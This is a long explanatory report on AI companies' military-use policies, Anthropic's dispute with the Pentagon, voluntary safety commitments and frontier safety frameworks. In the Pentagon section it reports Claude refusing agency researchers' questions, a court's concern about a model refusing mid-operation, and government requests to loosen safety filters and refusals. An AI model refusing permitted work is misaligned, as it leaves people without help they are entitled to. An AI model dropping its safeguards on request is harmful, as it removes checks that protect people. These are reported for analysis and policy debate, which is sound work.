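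Google employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at offices in New York and California in April 2024, and Google fired about 50 people. Pichai told staff that week that the company was a business and not a place to debate politics. The following month, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter, which Time made public in August, arguing that military work conflicted with the AI Principles. According to Time, Lila Ibrahim responded at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Less than eight months later, Google deleted the AI Principles' limits on weapons and surveillance, which had supported that assurance.

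### Google's agreements with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. Google was to brief it on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI".

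By December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini and is open to all defence personnel, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for unclassified work. On 27 April it signed an agreement covering classified work for "any lawful government purpose".

The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported terms that the technology site The Information had obtained from a person familiar with the deal. The parties agreed that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The deal gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

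Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that words such as "is not intended for" carry no legal weight, so on his reading the Pentagon could use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Unlike the flat prohibition of 2018, these limits do not make clear what would violate them, and outsiders could not see a violation if one occurred.

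More than 600 employees made a similar point in a letter to Pichai on the day of the signing. They argued that Google's representatives cannot know how the military uses a model on a classified network, so the only way to guarantee that Google has no part in serious harm is to refuse classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Google replied that the contract extended an existing agreement and that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. This did not address the employees' argument, because the commitment gives Google no way to see what happens on the network. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust the leadership.

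The letter passed 700 signatures within days, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, Collins reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Two DeepMind researchers had left by late October, and the BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Google is not known to have changed any term of the agreement in response, though in 2018 a staff protest led it to end its part in Project Maven.

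### How OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic changed their policies

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept its ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. On 27 February 2026, it reportedly finalised a deal to put its models on classified networks, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". On 8 July it published principles for national security work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

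Those limits are firmer than Google's, at least as OpenAI describes them. OpenAI also says it kept full control of its "safety stack", the protective systems around its models. The documents The Intercept obtained are not enough to check this, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight. In two of them, the Pentagon appears to have asked OpenAI to make its models refuse fewer military requests. Both parties replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision.

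Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, but its terms prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024, it made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. Fortune (2024) noted later that month that much of the military's work with generative AI consisted of small projects and tests. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for their own purposes. Meta had little ability to enforce the ban once someone had downloaded the model, so the ban mostly restrained those who respected the terms, including the American contractors Meta now exempted.

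Anthropic, which later resisted the Pentagon, relaxed its rules before Google did. In June 2024 it made exceptions that let selected government agencies use its model Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons. That November it partnered with Amazon and the defence software company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

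### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute arose in early 2026, during talks about extending Anthropic's July 2025 contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says Anthropic meant weapons that can identify targets and fire on them.

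Pentagon officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The blogger drew337494 pointed out in *Perfectly Transparent* that these threats contradict each other, since Claude can hardly be both essential to the country's defence and a danger to it. The supply chain threat might still make sense if officials meant that they could not rely on a supplier with a veto, which is roughly what the government later argued in court.

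Anthropic did not give way. In late February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally issued on 3 March under two laws. It allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts and from work that other contractors do for it, so Anthropic stood to lose other business as well as its contract, which was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached their own classified agreements. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals for its classified networks with a group of companies that also included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. DW noted that Anthropic was not among them.

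Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down and permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

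On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" where the first refers to an adversary. The majority therefore concluded that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but treated this as harmless error.

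The court was persuaded largely by evidence about the limits themselves. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the court thought this concern reasonable. Commanders have good reason to want to know in advance what a tool will do, but they could have learned that from a contract that named two prohibited uses. The Pentagon could also have let the contract lapse and bought another model, without barring its other contractors from using Claude on military work.

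Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, made a related objection in a brief of 20 October, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also argued that Hegseth had made his decision before he found reasons for it.

The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit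 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic still has some government customers. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government.

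### The military work Anthropic accepted

Some critics think Anthropic's two limits left out far too much. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. According to The Decoder, the forces used Claude inside a system that grew out of Project Maven and that Palantir now sells. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

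Anthropic's limit allows a model to identify targets as long as a person decides whether to fire. The protection this gives depends on how closely that person checks what the model proposes. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports a warning from Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about over-reliance on AI in military command centres. Anthropic's other limit covers only *domestic* mass surveillance. OpenAI and Google now use the same word, so none of these limits protects people in other countries. Google's 2018 exclusion was not restricted to domestic surveillance.

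Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI began to speak of "firm red lines" long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". She thought this cast doubt on the limits. Her criticism of the companies' image is fair, but a company can help build some autonomous systems and, without contradiction, refuse to let its model choose and attack targets on its own.

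### Did the companies keep only the cheap limits?

A cynic would say that companies kept the limits only while doing so lost them little business. Google's history fits this fairly well. It wrote the weapons exclusion after deciding to leave Project Maven, and deleted it five months before signing a contract worth up to $200 million. IBTimes UK put the Pentagon's annual AI budget at $13.4 billion by 2026. The deletion also suggests that somebody at Google thought the exclusion was an obstacle. An agreement for "any lawful government purpose" would have been very hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy AI in weapons.

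Anthropic is the obvious counterexample. It knew the consequences before it refused, and competitors took the business. Both courts traced the government's action to Anthropic's stance, though the California court emphasised its public statements and the D.C. Circuit emphasised its refusal of a contract term. This is better evidence that a limit affected a company's conduct than anything in Google's record. Still, the limits Anthropic defended in 2026 were narrower than those it had published in June 2024, when it still banned any use of Claude to design or use weapons. It seems to have given up the restrictions that blocked most military work and kept the last two despite losing business and facing government action.

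The more charitable explanation, which has some merit, is that the companies revised their rules in good faith because the technology and the world had changed. The 2018 exclusion depended on a technology's "principal purpose". That made sense for a program that tags objects in drone footage, but a general-purpose model has no principal purpose, so the exclusion would hardly have restricted it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also persuaded many people that democracies need better weapons. And a company that changes its rules in public is at least more honest than one that keeps them published and ignores them.

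But a company that found its weapons rule out of date could have rewritten it to forbid particular uses, as OpenAI says it has done in its contracts. Google instead removed its rule, months after a senior executive had reassured staff that DeepMind would not work on weapons or mass surveillance. The good-faith explanation is therefore plausible for Anthropic and weak for Google. For OpenAI, it depends on a contract that the public can't read in full. OpenAI claims much the same limits that Anthropic demanded, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and blacklisted Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's wording gives the military more freedom, or perhaps officials simply objected to Anthropic.

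One supplier's refusal may also change little about what the military does, because its limits bind only that company and the Pentagon can buy from another. By February 2026 xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use", and officials were confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), though people close to the talks were less sure. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), called the result "regulation by contract", meaning that the Pentagon and its suppliers increasingly settle the rules for military AI between themselves.

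## Did companies keep the promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024?

Google could delete its rule against weapons on its own because it hadn't promised anyone in particular to keep it. In 2023 and 2024, Google and other AI companies also made promises to governments. Sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House, and a partly different group of sixteen agreed to another set at a summit in Seoul. No government could punish a company for breaking these promises, and the same is true of the White House accord of September 2026. Researchers found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised the White House. Ten of the sixteen companies in the Seoul group had kept the main Seoul promise soon after its deadline.

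### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, using their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability of a model to copy itself;
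2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail, which uses suit them and how they performed in safety tests;
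7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about the technology.

Most of these are promises to follow a procedure, and few specify how much is enough. For example, a company that hired two outside experts for an afternoon could claim to have done external red-teaming. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it didn't cover a new model that was slightly weaker. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

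### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., August 2025) was the first comprehensive comparison of these promises with what companies had done. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

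Wang and colleagues searched for documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, technical reports and blog posts. They excluded leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the rest. This agreement is modest, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

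The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Every company described what its models can do, which also advertises them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitment lists.

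The companies did worst at protecting model weights. This commitment matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They scored sixteen companies on three indicators, for a maximum of 48 points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of 8, or 16.7%. The higher figure includes three more points, listed in the appendix, which Palantir received by default because they did not think it developed frontier models. Those points bring the total to 11, or 22.9%.

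The number of companies scoring zero also changes, from eleven if Palantir gets no points, as in the main text, to ten if it gets its default points. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible, and gives 8 of 45 points, or 17.8%. The result is poor under all three methods. Companies have a good reason not to publish the details of their security, but those that scored points described some measures without obvious harm.

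### Google's 23 points

Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators, and 23 divided by 30 is 76.7%. The table shows where it lost the other seven points.

| Commitment | Google's points | What Google had not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | Tests of how models use tools and interact with other systems |
| Sharing information | 3 of 4 | Regular sharing of non-public information with government |
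| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 | Specific security for the weights; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Reports by outsiders | 1 of 2 | A new reward scheme |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | – |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Results of its external adversarial tests |
| Research on social risks | 4 of 4 | – |
| Social problems and education | 2 of 3 | A programme to help citizens understand AI |
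| **Total** | **23 of 30** | |

Google lost a point because it extended its existing reward scheme to AI instead of creating a new one, though researchers who find flaws are paid either way. Its failure to publish the results of external tests is more serious, because outsiders can't tell whether the tests found anything. The ranking also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewards for outsiders have only two. If all eight commitments counted equally, Google would score 72% and fall just behind Microsoft.

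Google was one of two companies to earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues awarded it because Google had included ethics reviews under its AI Principles in its preparations for a launch. The point may mean little, since the reviewers who had objected to Bard a few months before Google signed the commitments had no power to stop its release.

### What the scores leave open

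A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. Adobe, for instance, red-teamed its image generator Firefly but got no point for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it looked for.

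Some companies earned points because a promise did not apply to them. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for watermarking, but eight of them did not make models that produce sound or images. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 of 26, or 76.9%, and its lead over Google would almost disappear. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something else that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

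The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This seems right, because a large developer that publishes long technical reports for its customers and other researchers will satisfy many of the indicators without extra effort.

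The promises most plausibly had an effect where companies made new arrangements that match a particular promise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for sharing safety information, in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House that they would establish or join such a body. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. The timing is consistent with an effect, but the companies may have already planned the forum and promised it because they knew they could deliver it. To find out, researchers would need to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

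Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. Anthropic has come closest, with a web page that matches its promises to its actions, but this is still its own account. Such accounts can give a company more credit than outside researchers would. Meta claimed that it had shared information about risks with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

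### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul promises were more demanding in one respect, because they included a deadline. On 21 May 2024, the sixteen original signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China.

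Part of the text repeated what companies had told the White House, including promises to protect model weights and to encourage outsiders to report flaws, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Each company also made a new promise to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields. If a company's safeguards could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised to "not develop or deploy" the model at all, in the words quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. This commitment to pause went further than anything on the White House list. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so one that wanted to avoid pausing could set them very high.

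*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the Berkeley nonprofit METR, shows that ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework soon after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

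Four more companies joined after the summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR had added Nvidia, one of the later signatories, to its list and no longer described xAI's framework as a draft. But four of the original signatories still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

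Whether the Seoul promise led to a framework depends on the company. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, so it promised in Seoul to do something it had already done. The case is stronger for companies like Cohere, whose framework (linked in METR, 2025) is dated February 2025. The deadline fell in that month and seems the most likely reason for the timing. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. A public promise to produce a specific document by a set date therefore seems to have increased the number of frameworks, though the count doesn't measure their quality.

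### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had its framework in place by the deadline, but its release of a model the following month led to accusations that it had broken other Seoul promises. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model available at the time, free for anyone to use. It published nothing about the model's safety tests that day, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI.

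Google first replied to questions on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April there was still no card. PauseAI notes that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the role of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

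Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it made a "preview" version of essentially the same model available. The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. None of the further technical reports it published by June named the testers or made clear whether they included a government.

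On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). According to TIME, they included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Their open letter, which PauseAI published, said the release of its model set "a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. Google confirmed to TIME that it had not given the AI Security Institute access to the model before the release.

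Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise you consider. In Seoul it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. That promise has no deadline, so Google could say it kept its word, though slowly. But the "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because anyone could misuse the model on 25 March whatever Google called it. A model card published three weeks later also doesn't help people who have to decide on the first day whether the model is safe to use.

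Google had also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had done its own tests before deployment, and the wording "as appropriate" allows it to decide that the British institute's evaluation was not appropriate. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of this promise, which seems fair.

The most serious charge is that Google broke its promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Under this wording, a company may involve nobody, but it must say so. Google gave no such explanation in the card or the later reports, even after reporters had asked. The promise could be read as requiring only a general explanation of how Google works with outsiders, not one for every model. Even so, the spokesperson could have answered Fortune in one sentence in April,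 and I see no security or commercial reason to withhold that answer until the summer.

Another objection is that the dispute was about the wrong date. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, when thieves could steal it or employees could misuse it. On this view, reporting early to people who can act on the information matters more than publishing a card on launch day. This is a good argument for a better promise, but Google was still obliged to keep the promise it made.

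### Reports on other models

Fortune noted at the time that OpenAI had also published late. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February. The delay was one day longer than Google's, although at first only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use the tool. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had relied on the word "experimental" in much the same way. Both companies decided for themselves how to classify their models, and therefore what they owed the public.

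The reports' contents vary as much as their dates. Wang and colleagues looked at the documents for each company's leading model at the end of 2024. OpenAI's system card for o1 gave results from outside red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 included red-teaming results but no safety results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming for its Nova models but did not publish the results. All three companies would get the same score if they were graded only on whether they had published a report.

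### Has reporting improved?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more than the promises to governments. Its 100 indicators range from training data and energy use to safety tests and the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Google lost 6 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025.

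The average score fell partly because the index changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, all with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, which makes language models for businesses, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

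One sign that a company is keeping its promises is that it tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results when the model comes out. Google failed to do this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests but reveal much less about their methods, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests. Only some companies let third parties evaluate a model before release.

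The index ranks companies very differently from the study of the White House commitments, although two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. IBM scored only 53% on the White House commitments but 95 out of 100 on the index, the highest score in the index's history. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the six best performers on the commitments but rank in the middle of the index. The index covers topics such as training data and computing power, which the companies never promised the White House they would disclose. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

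Companies have also become less willing to report on their own transparency. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report themselves.

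## What do the companies' safety frameworks commit them to?

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are their most detailed public statements about severe risks. A typical framework commits a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards if it finds any, and weigh the remaining risk before a release. The company usually keeps the right to decide what counts as dangerous and how much protection is enough. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve frameworks against standards from older high-risk industries, and the best scored 34%.

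### From a named risk to a decision

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023. The companies' versions differ in length and vocabulary, but the steps are much the same.

A company starts by naming a risk, for example that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It works out how this could happen, including which steps most people fail at and what help would get them through. It then sets a capability threshold based on this analysis, such as the ability to guide a person with basic training through the hardest steps. Nobody can test for this by having someone build a weapon, so the company tests the model with substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. Many companies also set a warning level somewhat below the threshold, because a model can improve between tests.

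If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model weights from theft. Deployment safeguards, such as account monitoring and training the model to refuse some requests, limit what users can get from it. The company tests these safeguards too. Someone then judges the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. The company reports some of this to the public or to a government.

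This arrangement lets a company make a promise without having to predict when, or whether, dangerous AI will arrive. If no model ever reaches the threshold, the company has spent money only on testing. But a weakness at any step can undo the others, for example if the safeguards are optional or if the company can always conclude that a model has not reached the threshold.

### One threshold in Google's framework

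Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google sets five "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one covers cyberattacks, one covers manipulation, and two cover models that speed up or automate AI research. Google also sets two lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

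A model reaches the weapons threshold if, in Google's "reference scenarios", it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the size of an attack, so a small rise in the chance of a very deadly attack could count. Google measures the help against a world without generative AI. This baseline is strict because a model can reach the threshold even if rival chatbots are just as helpful.

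The rest of the definition is loose. Google does not publish the scenarios or say how many deaths would count as "severe". The lower tracked level for weapons concerns the same people and the same kind of help, and differs mainly in the word "significant". Publishing the scenarios in full might help an attacker, but a figure for deaths seems unlikely to.

Google promises to assess each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It tries to test the model with the tools and computing power that a determined user might add, so the tests don't understate its abilities. Google gives a later version a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release, such as to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the risk would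 be acceptable even with a model that had reached the threshold.

If the results set off the alarm, Google works out how close the model is to the threshold and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google thinks the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold, the plan may be to change the alarm's setting. Google does not promise to publish either the old setting or the new one, so an outsider could not tell whether it made the change because the alarm went off too early, which would be reasonable, or because the alarm had become inconvenient.

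Google recommends a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for a model that has reached the weapons threshold. The standard builds on a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and adds protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These include background checks and a round-the-clock incident response team. Google can accept less if it judges its existing security "adequate", perhaps because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which would remove the need to protect them from theft.

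Google also promises to develop deployment safeguards, which "may include" monitoring, identity checks and rewards for people who find flaws. It tests the safeguards and writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the reviews of these cases as "detailed analyses demonstrating how risks have been reduced to manageable levels".

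Google's firmest commitment is to release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. This is a limited commitment to pause, since a model that fails the review must wait. But Google does not name the body or specify what is acceptable. It also allows the reviewers to consider what is already on the market, so the strict baseline used at the start of the process no longer applies when they make their decision. If a rival's model has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards, the reviewers may conclude that releasing Google's model adds little risk.

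The document's governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but it describes neither. A staff member of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The analyst also noted that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when, how or with what information. The framework therefore would not settle a dispute between King's team and Kavukcuoglu.

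At this threshold, Google's framework requires deployment safeguards only for releases outside the company. Google may keep training the model and using it internally without them, because it thinks ordinary controls on staff are enough to prevent misuse. The security requirement also covers further development, so inadequate security could in principle stop training. But Google does not say that it would stop, and it decides for itself whether its security is adequate. Google had made a broader commitment in Seoul, where it promised to "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not keep within limits.

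Google's promise to report is also narrow. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities where this would help. A model that passed its review would not normally meet that description, so under this clause Google could release a model at the weapons threshold without telling a government. Google does not promise in the framework to tell the public either.

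In practice, Google reports more than this. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi read Argon's 14-page model card and 217-page safety report and found that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, an uncomfortable admission for a company to make about its main product. The blogger also complained that it was often impossible to tell what the scores meant.

An outsider could prove a breach fairly easily if Google released a new frontier model to everyone without any assessment, or without any decision by a responsible body. Most other accusations would be disagreements with Google's judgement.

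Google sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the higher one if it can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google's managers would probably notice if a model could do this. A model reaches the lower one if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates, so the acceleration must already have happened. Google relies on its earlier alarm to catch such a model in time. For the higher threshold, Google recommends much stronger security, but adds that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

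### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies, all signatories of the Seoul commitments, against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes deciding how much risk to accept), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it thought more important.

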